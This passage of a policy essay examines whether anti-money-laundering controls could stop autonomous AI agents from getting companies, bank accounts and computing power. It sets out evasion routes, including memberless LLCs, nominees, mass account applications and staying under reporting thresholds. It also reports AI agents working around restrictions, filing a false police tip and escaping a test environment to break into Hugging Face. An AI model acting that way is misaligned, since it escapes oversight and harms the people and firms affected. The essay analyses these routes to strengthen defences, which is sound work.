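The largest fall followed a much weaker rule. A limited partnership is a business made up of partners, who can be people or companies. In Scotland it is also a legal person, so it can own property in its own name. Scottish limited partnerships did not have to name the people who controlled them before 2017. Between 2011–12 and 2015–16, new registrations rose by 237 percent in Scotland and by 42 percent in the rest of the UK, according to the UK government (2017). Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that one laundering scheme used more than 100 Scottish partnerships to move up to $80 billion out of Russia.

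In the summer of 2017 the government extended the ownership register to Scottish partnerships. By the last quarter of 2017, new registrations of these partnerships had dropped by 80 percent, to their lowest level in seven years. Open Ownership's *Early impacts of public beneficial ownership registers* treats this as strong initial evidence of deterrence, but accepts that other causes may have contributed.

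There are good reasons to discount the 80 percent drop. It is measured from a peak at the end of 2015, eighteen months before the rule. But people still registered about 400 partnerships a month on average between January 2016 and mid-May 2017, so much of the drop probably came later. By then journalists and members of parliament were paying close attention to these partnerships, and CMS Law-Now's *Limited partnership reforms* (2018) attributes part of the decline to that scrutiny and to the closing of loopholes abroad.

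A bigger reason for doubt is that, according to official figures, five frontmen were responsible for more than half of the 6,800 partnerships registered in those months. If those five had switched to another product, registrations would have fallen by more than half even if no client had been deterred. There is some evidence of switching. FinanceFeeds' *Number of newly registered Scottish Limited Partnerships* reports that registrations of English limited partnerships, which the new rule did not cover, rose as the Scottish ones fell. It also cites an estimate that at least 140 English shell companies were fronting for websites selling binary options, a kind of online bet on prices.

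The rule also revealed little about the partnerships that remained. Scottish Financial News' *Secrecy still shrouds many Scottish firms* reported that Global Witness and its volunteers found 35 percent had not complied. An expert quoted years later by The Ferret, a Scottish investigative outlet, said that people overseas were still forming many new partnerships with highly opaque ownership. The rule probably made Scottish partnerships less attractive, but it is much harder to say whether it kept any criminal money out of the financial system.

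### Bank accounts

Tax authorities have had more success with bank accounts. Under an OECD standard, offshore banks report foreign customers' account details to tax authorities around the world. Several studies that Collin and colleagues cite found that offshore wealth fell significantly after such reforms. Others found that when the risk of discovery rises, some people start declaring what they had hidden. That is the best outcome for a tax authority, but Keller could hardly do the same, because declaring stolen money invites questions about where it came from.

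Much of the money that left the financial accounts seems to have gone into property, which the standard did not cover. The economists Jeanne Bomare and Ségal Le Guern Herry estimate that between 2013 and 2016 people put up to $45 billion into British property through offshore companies to avoid the standard. That is several times the £5.6 billion in purchases that the British property register may have prevented by the end of 2023. The register therefore partly closed a route that the standard had made popular.

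There is less evidence on the effect of punishing banks. Nazzari and Reuter's review noted that fines barely move banks' share prices, and Collin and colleagues' study of American property includes only an indirect test. They checked whether companies buying in the covered counties turned for mortgages to banks that American regulators had penalised since 2000, perhaps expecting laxer checks. The number of such purchases did not rise, though there was some sign that their total value did. The test could show whether buyers sought out lax banks, but not whether penalties made banks stricter.

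### Laws and conduct in 61 jurisdictions

Each of these studies follows one measure in one or two markets, but Findley and colleagues also made a much broader comparison. Their co-authors had built a dataset of the laws of 61 jurisdictions for each year from 1990 to 2015. It covers banking secrecy, suspicion reports, customer checks and, from 2000, whether companies had to register their beneficial owners. Factor analysis, a statistical technique, combines these into one score based on how the laws tend to vary together, so nobody has to decide which law matters most.

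On paper, controls have tightened greatly. By 2015 even the lowest-scoring places scored higher than most of the top scorers had in 1990. Rich countries reformed first and pressured tax havens to follow, and the havens later overtook most of them.

The researchers then compared the 2010 scores with how company service providers had answered in the first email experiment. Places with stricter laws had more compliant providers, with an r² of 0.17. Differences in the laws therefore account for about 17 percent of the variation in compliance, and the rest reflects other things, such as enforcement or chance. "Loose" would be a fairer description of the link than "relatively strong", which is what Findley and colleagues call it. The chart labels 22 places, and if those are all of them, a link at least this strong would appear by chance about one time in seventeen even if laws made no difference.

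The true link could be stronger than 0.17 because two problems with the data obscure it. The score includes laws on terrorist financing and shell banks, which have little to do with whether a company seller asks for a passport. Some places also had as few as ten replies, so a country whose providers comply half the time could easily score anywhere from 20 to 80 percent. But the United States is a real and very large exception, since its providers behaved far worse than would be expected from its laws.

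A comparison over time is less encouraging. The dataset shows a burst of reforms to ownership laws in 2012 and 2013, between the two rounds of the email experiment, but providers were no stricter in the second round. There was no comparison group unaffected by the reforms, so providers might have been even laxer without them.

### What the measures that worked have in common

The British property register and the American orders asked for much the same information, but they differed most clearly in who bears the loss when someone doesn't comply. In Britain, a foreign company that doesn't register can't properly buy or sell property, so the owner bears the loss without an investigation or a court case. In the United States, the duty fell on the insurer, whose liability was vague, and the buyer's house was apparently never at risk.

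Collin and colleagues put more weight on publicity. Journalists have used the British register for dozens of stories, while FinCEN did not publish the American reports and seldom shared them even with police. This explanation is plausible, but their data can't separate the effect of publicity from that of other differences. For instance, the British law was national and permanent, while FinCEN's orders covered 22 of about 3,000 counties and had to be renewed every six months.

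It is harder to show that verification mattered. Purchases fell under the property register, which requires a regulated firm to confirm each owner's identity, but registrations of Scottish partnerships fell further even though nobody checked the names they filed. Checks may matter more for people who keep their properties, since companies in the havens where nominees seemed most common kept most of theirs.

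The measures that changed behaviour also left other routes open. Account reporting did not cover houses, the Scottish rule did not cover English partnerships, and the property register does not publicly show the people behind trusts. The fewer routes a measure leaves open, the more of the fall in activity is likely to be a real loss to criminals, but none of these studies traced where the missing money went.

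Of these measures, the British property register would trouble Keller the most, because she wants a house, which she can't move out of the register's reach. She could still put a friend's name on the form, but the friend would then be the recorded owner of a $2 million property. If they fell out, Keller could hardly go to court to get it back.

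## What AI agents can own, open and pay for today

An AI agent could not put Keller's house in its own name or sue anyone, because American law does not treat software as a person. Under FATF's standard, only a human being can be a beneficial owner. But a company like Alder can own a house and sue, so how much an agent could do through one depends largely on whether the company can follow the agent's decisions with no human in charge.

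### A company with no members

The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argues that it can. *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, 2016) describes a technique that relies on the flexibility of American LLCs, whose members can write almost any rules they like into the operating agreement, the contract that governs the company.

Bayern's *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) describes a four-step technique for putting an LLC under a program's control. Suppose Keller tries it. She forms an LLC, Alder, with herself as its only member. She has Alder adopt an operating agreement under which it does whatever a certain program decides. She transfers the program and the computer it runs on to Alder. Then she resigns, which leaves Alder with no members and nobody inside it who can overrule the program.

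The last step does not have to end the company. Under the model act that more than twenty states follow, an LLC dissolves by default after 90 days in a row without members. *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (Bayern, 2019) points out that the operating agreement can change this. New York's statute allows 180 days or any other period the agreement sets.

The lawyer Matthew Scherer disagrees in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (Scherer, 2018). As Bayern summarises the objection, courts would not let an LLC continue after its only member had left, because this would defeat the purpose of the statutes even if it fits their wording. Bayern replies that it is hard to see who would bring the case. If such a company buys a house, the seller gets paid and has no reason to ask for the operating agreement. Keller could also avoid the objection by forming two LLCs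 that own each other, so that each has a member. Only one state needs to allow the technique, because courts elsewhere decide a company's internal affairs under the law of the state where it was formed.

Bayern's reply is more convincing about practice than about law. Satisfied sellers won't sue, but an unpaid creditor or a tax authority might, and a judge would then have a good reason to examine the company. Bayern accepts that outside regulation still applies and that a company whose software can't hire a lawyer would lose lawsuits by default. Bayern also notes that software needs only one cooperative person to run a company, since the sole member of an ordinary LLC can choose not to interfere. The dispute with Scherer therefore matters mainly if that person might change their mind or be arrested.

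Without members, Alder would have trouble opening an account at an American bank, because it could not truthfully name a person who runs it. But Keller could open the account before resigning. Banks no longer have to routinely repeat the ownership check, so the bank's file might still name her years later.

### Competition between states

Bayern has written that legislatures could easily amend their LLC laws if they disliked the result. The law professor Lynn LoPucki thinks this is wrong, because states and countries earn money by selling company registrations and so are reluctant to add restrictions. If one added them, founders would register elsewhere, and existing companies could move their registration. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, uses that term for companies without human controllers and expects them to do best in crime, because they are hard to catch and impossible to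 punish.

LoPucki says governments would need to regulate how developers program advanced AI, ban algorithms from controlling companies, make every company reveal its beneficial owners, and trace money across borders in real time.

Events since 2018 have partly tested the third. LoPucki cited a forecast that gave an American ownership bill a 1 percent chance of passing in 2016. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act within five years, so the forecast was a poor guide. The Treasury later exempted nearly all companies, which is close to the outcome LoPucki expected, but the states' competition for fees did not cause the exemption.

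### Laws that deny AI personhood

Since 2022, legislators in twelve US states have introduced bills that deny AI personhood, declare AI non-conscious or do something related, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Four of the bills passed, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee.

Three of the four laws deny AI legal personhood. According to *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026), Idaho's 2022 law says that AI "shall not be granted personhood", and Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise it. Both laws also deny personhood to animals and nature. North Dakota's bill began as a similar ban, but legislators replaced it with a general definition of "person" that does not prohibit anything. According to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, Tennessee's law, which became final in April 2026, excludes AI, software and any type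 of machine from the state code's definition of "person".

These laws would stop a court from treating an agent as the owner of a house. It is much less clear that they stop an agent from running a company that owns one, because in Bayern's technique the company is the legal person and the software doesn't need to be. Scholars disagree on this. Liebman cites an article by Linda Halsey, who argues that Idaho's ban conflicts with the legal personhood of companies operated through AI and that the state should repeal the ban.

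As introduced, Ohio's H.B. 469 would bar AI systems from owning property and from holding a leadership position in a business (Strohacker 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). If it passed, a founder in Ohio could still form the company in another state, which is LoPucki's objection.

### Delaware's draft

Delaware, where nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered, is considering the opposite approach. In 2025 its legislature told the state's AI commission to design a test programme for agents in corporate governance. Government Technology reported that the Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told the commission an agent probably could not start an LLC because of the "human touches" in the state's rules. A June 2026 draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create an "artificial intelligence company" (AIC), which an AI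 agent would manage without routine human supervision. Legislators had not introduced the bill by 19 November, according to Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026).

The draft blocks both of Bayern's routes for this kind of company. An AIC must have exactly one member and dissolves if it has none, and one AIC can't be the member of another. The member puts up the capital. If the Secretary of State set the minimum at $100,000 and the company owed $50,000, it would need more than $150,000 in assets, including at least $100,000 in cash or something close to it. The member is not liable for the company's debts as long as it keeps the company adequately capitalised and does not use it for fraud or let it act outside its stated purpose. The agent must document every action in a signed record. The law would presume that the agent knows whatever it can derive from its training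 and intends the foreseeable results of its actions, so that nobody could use ignorance as an excuse.

A committee would approve each applicant, a test could last up to two years, officials could shut the company down, and banking would be off limits.

The draft is weaker on who is behind the company. An applicant must be a Delaware entity, such as an LLC, which doesn't have to tell the state who its members are. Applicants would have to name an individual as a point of contact and provide the criminal records of key personnel, but the draft doesn't require them to disclose their owners. On its face, the draft doesn't exclude an LLC that no longer has any members. The committee could ask for more, but most of what it received would be exempt from public records requests, so outsiders couldn't check the answers as Global Witness did in Britain.

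In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026), the Secretary of State and the head of Norm Ai, the company leading the project with the state, argue that a ban would fail and push the activity offshore. They say a recognised company gives courts someone to hold responsible. This is a good argument for businesses that want recognition, but the new entity would do little to stop people from hiding an agent, since they could use an ordinary LLC instead of applying.

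In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog as *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), Claudio Zucca, an economist at the European Investment Bank, objects that an owner can split one business among many AI entities because they cost almost nothing to create. If each entity must hold $10,000 in capital, an owner with 100 of them has $1 million in total. But if one entity causes an accident that does $1 million of damage, the victims can claim only that entity's $10,000. Delaware's draft requires a separate application for each innovation, which would limit this kind of splitting during the test, but not if the state later let everyone create AI entities.

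*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) opposes legal personhood for AI altogether and recommends that natural persons keep control of companies. But a company can meet such a rule on paper by appointing a nominee.

### Paying from a human's account

Agents already do business without any of this. Quinn describes Andon Market, an experimental San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026, where an agent called Luna sets prices, manages stock and hires employees.

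Most AI agents that spend money spend a human's money. Mastercard, Google and Visa all announced systems for this in 2025. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records permission in signed digital documents called mandates. If a customer asks an agent to buy six oak chairs for no more than $900, one mandate records that instruction and another records the exact chairs and price. If the customer is present, they sign the second mandate. If they are away, they sign the first in advance, and the agent can buy only within its limits. If the customer later disputes the payment, the bank can compare the two. With Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, the agent attaches a cryptographic signature to its requests so that merchants can tell an approved agent from other automated traffic.

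These systems make honest agents easier to trace to the people responsible for them. They can't help trace an agent that types a card number into an ordinary checkout page, where it looks much like any other customer. The bank checked the human's identity when they opened the account, so an agent with the login doesn't need to pass an identity check. The remaining control is payment monitoring, which looks for unusual payments without trying to identify who or what made them.

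A program can create a cryptocurrency wallet by itself, with no human account holder and no provider to check anyone's identity. Regulated exchanges must identify customers who want to turn the coins into dollars, so an agent faces an identity check only if it needs ordinary money.

### Passing an identity check

*RepliBench* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested skills that an AI agent would need to copy itself and keep running on its own, including obtaining money and computing power. Its 65 tasks were divided into 20 groups, and in 15 of them the best model then available, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Models could rent computers from cloud providers but struggled with the identity checks that financial firms use.

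That result is now out of date. By the end of 2025, the institute had reported that success on its self-replication tests rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent. This overall rate doesn't show whether agents got better at passing identity checks. *RepliBench* also tested skills separately, so a high score would not prove that an agent could replicate itself from start to finish without being noticed.

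Human criminals have already used AI to get past the checks. In November 2024 FinCEN warned banks about deepfakes, realistic images, audio or video made with AI. Reports of suspected deepfakes had increased since 2023. Criminals had altered or generated photographs for identity documents, opened accounts with those documents, and used the accounts to receive money from other frauds. Banks often discovered this only when they rechecked the account-opening documents. FinCEN suggested examining image files for signs of alteration, using detection software, and asking customers to confirm their identity live by audio or video. It acknowledged that criminals might be able to generate the live responses too, though these might contain inconsistencies.

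The warning shows that forgeries sometimes work, but not how often, because FinCEN had no count of the forgeries that banks rejected or never noticed. It also covers people who used AI as a tool, not agents opening accounts themselves. An agent trying to open an account would need the same kind of forgery or a real person's genuine documents, which no forgery detector would catch.

### How long it takes to notice

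An agent's developer may be better placed than any bank to notice misconduct, since it can record everything the agent does. Anthropic (2026) reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July one of the models, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

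The two months include the time Anthropic took to tell the police, so detection may have been faster. The site also marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic called the overall impact minimal. None of these actions is evidence that Claude was trying to acquire money. But Keller moved $400,000 through Alder in about a week, and an agent working at that speed could have done so several times before the Philadelphia police heard about the tip.

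## How far the record on money launderers applies to AI agents

The evidence on human launderers suggests a short argument about AI agents:

1. Company providers, banks and monitoring software often fail to stop people who are determined to get past them.
2. An AI agent set on getting money would be at least as capable as those people.
3. So these controls would not stop the agent either.

The argument concerns an agent that acts without its operator's knowledge. If Keller ran the agent herself and lent it her name and accounts, the bank would still be dealing with a human criminal with better software, and the record on money launderers would apply almost unchanged.

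The first premise holds best for forming a company, where about one email in twelve brought an offer that required no identification. It is less certain for bank accounts, because prosecutors can count the accounts a launderer opened, such as the 170 in the Georgia case, but nobody has counted the applications that banks refused. The launderers who got through also had help that an agent may lack. They put friends, students or paid strangers on the forms, and some bribed bank staff.

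The second premise mixes up skill and position. AI agents probably have the skill. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) recounts how an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment in 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But a launderer can walk into a bank with a passport, whereas software has to fake a person or find a real one to act for it.

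The conclusion depends on what "stop" means. Controls that can't keep every agent out might still limit how much money one can hold.

### What makes an agent harder to stop

AML law targets the proceeds of crime, and an agent that earned its money honestly would have none. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study agents that would pay their own way, which requires expected income to cover the cost of computing, tools and failed attempts. They cite a developer who said an agent had earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, and an AI company that put the cost of running its model at about a dollar an hour, or about $168 a week. The two figures describe different systems, so they don't prove that any agent has broken even. They also cite a 2025 test in which a leading agent completed only 2.5 percent of real freelance projects to a professional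 standard, though agents have improved a great deal since.

An agent that costs a dollar an hour to run needs about $720 a month. American banks' rules on transfers start at $3,000 and their rules on suspicion reports at $5,000, so an agent that moved only enough money to cover that cost might never reach either threshold.

An agent that earns its money honestly can still break the law. LoPucki points out that creating a fake human identity takes fraud, so an agent that used one to open an account would commit a crime in doing so. The check at account opening might catch this, but payment monitoring probably wouldn't, because the account would look like a freelancer's.

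Software also can't go to prison, and some of the controls that worked on humans, such as the British property register, worked by deterrence. An agent might still avoid actions that would lose it money or computing power. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib argue in *How to Count AIs* (2026) that any agent with a goal needs these resources, so the law can influence it by threatening to take them away. The threat can work on an agent that feels no fear, but only if somebody can find its assets.

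Being able to repeat attempts easily gives an agent little advantage in getting an offer of an anonymous company, because Keller needs only about ten emails to get one and can write them herself. The advantage is greater where success is rare. If one account application in a thousand succeeded, Keller would need about 2,300 for a 90 percent chance of success. She would probably give up long before that, but an agent need not. *Beyond the Sum* (2025) gives 100 requests a minute as a typical limit on automated payment systems. If banks set the same limit on account applications, an agent could submit 2,300 in 23 minutes.

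Finally, an agent can pay people to do things it can't do itself. Qu and colleagues describe RentaHuman, a platform where agents already hire people for physical tasks. An agent could as easily pay someone like Lu Zhang, the Auckland cook, to sign company papers.

### What makes an agent easier to stop

An agent starts without a legal identity. According to LoPucki, a program without a company can't open a bank account, and a fake human identity is never safe from discovery. Business partners also expect to meet the same person more than once.

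Banks are less prepared for an agent that uses a real person's account. In *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, Pape (2026) reports that two industry leaders told a conference in June that banks' fraud and identity controls were not built for software acting as the customer. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of agents in commerce, notes that if an agent controls the account, it is unclear who the customer is. The industry's answer is "know your agent", a phrase that Gordon (2026) attributes to the president of Ant Digital Technologies in *'Know your agent'*. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) turns this into questions for a firm to ask, including who operates the agent, what it may spend and who can revoke its authority. An honest operator can answer these questions, but an agent acting without its operator's knowledge would not present itself as an agent.

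Computing power may be a better place for a check. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that an agent can hold cryptocurrency without anyone's permission, but it runs on a computer that somebody can switch off. Arbel and colleagues compare a stolen copy of a model to DNA in a test tube, since it can do nothing until somebody runs it. They expect sellers of computing power to prefer customers they can sue, which would leave an escaped copy "effectively unbanked".

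Several proposals would make sellers of computing power check their customers as banks do. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls this "a natural extension" of the success of customer checks in finance, but the record in finance gives that claim little support. A better argument is that few firms sell computing power on a large scale, so a regulator could inspect all of them, which is impossible with hundreds of thousands of lawyers and accountants.

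The proposals also have gaps that Keller would recognise. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that a customer refused by one seller can split the work among others or go abroad. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that the checks suit a few large customers who train models for months, whereas running a finished model involves huge numbers of small automated requests. It also cites the argument that powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download, make such checks partly obsolete. An agent built on such a model could run on any sufficiently powerful computer, including one belonging to somebody it has deceived.

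Agents that rely on a company's hosted model leave better records than launderers do. The company logs each request against a customer's account and can suspend that account, but its staff must first know that something is wrong. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack on its systems while OpenAI separately noticed strange activity in one of its own tests. Chocron and colleagues report that nobody knew whose agent was responsible until the two investigations connected. OpenAI could shut the agent down, but nothing in the attack showed that Hugging Face should contact OpenAI.

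The last weakness is the human nominee who fronts for the agent. The state can imprison a nominee even if it can't imprison the agent, so people who understand what they are signing should be harder or more expensive to recruit. A nominee can also keep the money, and the agent couldn't sue to get it back. The agent might threaten the nominee or withhold later payments, but a nominee who already has $50,000 and no longer needs the agent has a good reason to disappear.

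### Why the interception rate is the wrong measure

If 100 agents each tried to hold $10,000 and the authorities stopped 99 of them, the interception rate would be 99 percent, far higher than any published rate for criminals. The controls would still have failed if their aim was to deny every agent an independent income.

Controls can also succeed despite a low seizure rate. If the authorities seized $20,000 from an agent that held $1 million, the rate would be only 2 percent. But if the controls had kept that agent from ever reaching $10 million, they might have done what their designers wanted.

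The rate also leaves out time. Money that the police freeze after a year counts the same as money they freeze the next day, though the agent has had a year to earn more with it. Lawful earnings don't enter the rate because its denominator is the proceeds of crime, so an agent could support itself through freelance work for years without changing any figure that Europol or the UN publishes.

More useful measures would be the chance that at least one agent gets through, how much it can hold, and for how long.

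### A model with three gates

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an agent has to get a company from a provider, then an account from a bank, and then avoid being cut off by payment monitoring in its first month. Its chances are 10 percent, 5 percent and 80 percent. If the gates are independent, its chance of passing all three is the product:

0.10 × 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.004, or 0.4 percent.

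Repeated tries raise the chance at each gate, by the same formula as for emails to company providers.

| Assumption | Provider | Bank | Monitoring | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One try at each gate | 10% | 5% | 80% | 0.4% |
| Up to 20 providers and 20 banks | 88% | 64% | 80% | 45% |
| Up to 3 providers and 3 banks | 27% | 14% | 80% | 3.1% |
| Up to 20 of each, but all the banks use one check | 88% | 5% | 80% | 3.5% |
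| One try, and whatever satisfies the bank also satisfies the provider | 10% | 50% | 80% | 4.0% |

Forty applications raise the agent's chance of success from one in 250 to almost one in two, because it can take the same company to the next bank once it has one. If it had to start over after each failure, 20 complete attempts would give it only a 7.7 percent chance.

A cap on attempts therefore helps. With three tries at each of the first two gates, the agent's chance is 3.1 percent. But firms can enforce a cap only if they recognise the same applicant under a different name, which neither company providers nor banks can routinely do. Britain's personal codes for company directors and owners partly address this. If each new company needs another verified person, the agent's attempts are limited by the number of people it can recruit, and it can't add people as easily as it can copy software.

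The last two rows drop the assumption that safeguards fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much this assumption matters for the methods developers use to make AI systems safe. Ten safeguards that each fail a tenth of the time will all fail at once in one case in ten billion if their failures are independent, but in one case in ten if they always fail together.

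Financial gates often fail together because they check the same thing. A nominee with a genuine passport satisfies the provider, the register and the bank. In the last row, every application the bank would accept also passes the provider, so the provider adds no protection. Of every 100 applications, ten pass the provider and five of those pass the bank. An agent with one try at each gate therefore has a 5% chance of passing both, ten times what it would be if the two checks were independent.

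When all the banks use the same check, 20 applications amount to one, and the agent's overall chance drops from 45 to 3.5 percent. But an agent that beats the check can beat it at every bank. The 20 banks open one account on average whether their checks are independent or shared. With independent checks, the agent has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one account, while with a shared check it has a 5 percent chance of getting all 20. Such repeated failures could become a practical problem if banks come to rely on similar AI tools. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about software security, cites evidence that different AI models make increasingly similar mistakes as they become more capable.

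LoPucki uses the same kind of reasoning about laws. If ten jurisdictions each had a 90 percent chance of banning companies run by algorithms, an algorithm with a company in each could expect one company to survive. That is only an average, and if the legislatures decided independently, there would be a 35 percent chance that all ten passed the ban. Legislatures copy one another, so the chance of ten bans is probably higher, and so is the chance that most of them do nothing.

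Using more agents also raises the chance that at least one gets through. If 100 agents each tried every gate once, and each had the original 0.4 percent chance of passing them all, the chance that at least one got through would be 33 percent.

The model so far covers only the first month. Suppose the agent does get in, opens two new accounts every month, and loses 20 percent of its open accounts to monitoring each month. Its total settles at ten accounts, where the two it loses each month match the two it opens. The average account lasts five months, and about 7 percent last longer than a year. If no account can hold more than $10,000, the agent never holds more than $100,000 in them. Doubling the closure rate would halve that limit. When a bank closes an account, though, it normally returns the balance to the holder.

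The outcome changes if an agent's copies can make further copies. To persist, a family of self-copying agents must make copies faster than others can shut them down, according to Qu and colleagues. Suppose each copy earns enough to produce 0.3 new copies a month. If only the bank is watching and it cuts off 20 percent of the copies each month, the family grows by 10 percent a month and roughly triples in a year. If the bank still cuts off 20 percent and the firm that supplies the model independently finds and suspends 20 percent, the two together stop 36 percent. The family then shrinks by 6 percent a month and falls by about half in a year.

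### Choosing a goal

The record on human launderers is close to decisive evidence that controls cannot keep every agent away from money. Qu and colleagues conclude that control by banks, platforms and governments affects the "prevalence, not existence" of self-funding agents. An agent that already has its operator's login starts beyond the first two gates, and whether it gets the login depends on how carefully the operator guards it. A more hopeful possibility is that agents with no human help are rare and much less likely to succeed than the human launderers on whom we have evidence. Ten agents with a 0.4 percent chance each would have only about a 4 percent chance of producing a success. But the number of agents is likely to rise, and each success could pay for further attempts.

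Limiting scale looks more realistic. A small balance can pass as a freelancer's, but a large one needs a plausible source, and each additional account requires another company, person or lie. A spending limit could also apply directly to the agent. Arbel and colleagues propose a public registry of companies run by AI agents and owned by identifiable humans. It would record, for example, that a particular agent may commit its company to no more than $10,000. A seller would check the registry in a fraction of a second, and a larger purchase would fail, like a card payment over the cardholder's limit.

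This works only if sellers refuse unregistered agents. Arbel and colleagues expect some sellers to be complicit and others to prefer not to know, so they want the law to require the check. Company providers have often ignored a similar obligation, although software that rejects every unregistered agent would leave less to a clerk's judgement. The 170 accounts in the Georgia case suggest that a limit on each account restrains only an agent that can't open more accounts.

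The same difficulty arises with computing power. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes audits that would calculate each cloud customer's total computing use from the number and speed of the chips, how heavily the customer used them and for how long. A customer could evade a limit by spreading work over several providers, so the providers would probably have to share their figures. An agent that only needs enough computing power to keep itself running would fall far below even a good limit.

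Slowing an agent's growth depends on how quickly others react, and banks' record on that is mixed. TD Bank's monitoring gap lasted more than six years, but FinCEN's partners froze about half of the money that victims reported quickly. If an agent earned its money honestly rather than by theft, there would be no victims to report it, and its bank would have little reason to act. Sceptics can fairly say that financial controls would be slowest against the agent that is hardest to distinguish from a business. The optimistic case is that other firms could also act, particularly those supplying the agent's model and computers. Even modest efforts by several of them can reverse its growth if each notices things the others miss.

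The most encouraging part of the record is that banks' reports leave a trail investigators can use later, even if nobody acted on them at the time. That trail is less useful against an agent than against Keller. Convicting her three years later still punishes her and may deter others, but reading a report about an agent three years later helps only if the agent is still running and somebody can still switch it off.

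The trail can also end at a nominee, and Chocron and colleagues have tested a way to continue it. An authorised investigator places distinctive text, such as an unusual reference code, where a suspect agent will read it. The company that hosts the model then searches its logs for that text within a narrow period and finds the customer account behind the agent. In their tests, this was almost perfectly reliable when the operator was not trying to evade it. For operators who filter or rewrite what their agents read, they developed signals built into the meaning of the text, which are hard to remove without also removing information the agent needs for its task.

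Police working with a bank could do the same by putting a code in an ordinary message to the customer. If the code turned up in a model company's logs, police would know that software was handling Alder's messages and which of the model company's customers was paying for it. That customer might be using another false name, and the method doesn't work on an agent that runs its own copy of a model. Even so, police have no comparable way to trace a human launderer's nominee to the person giving the orders.
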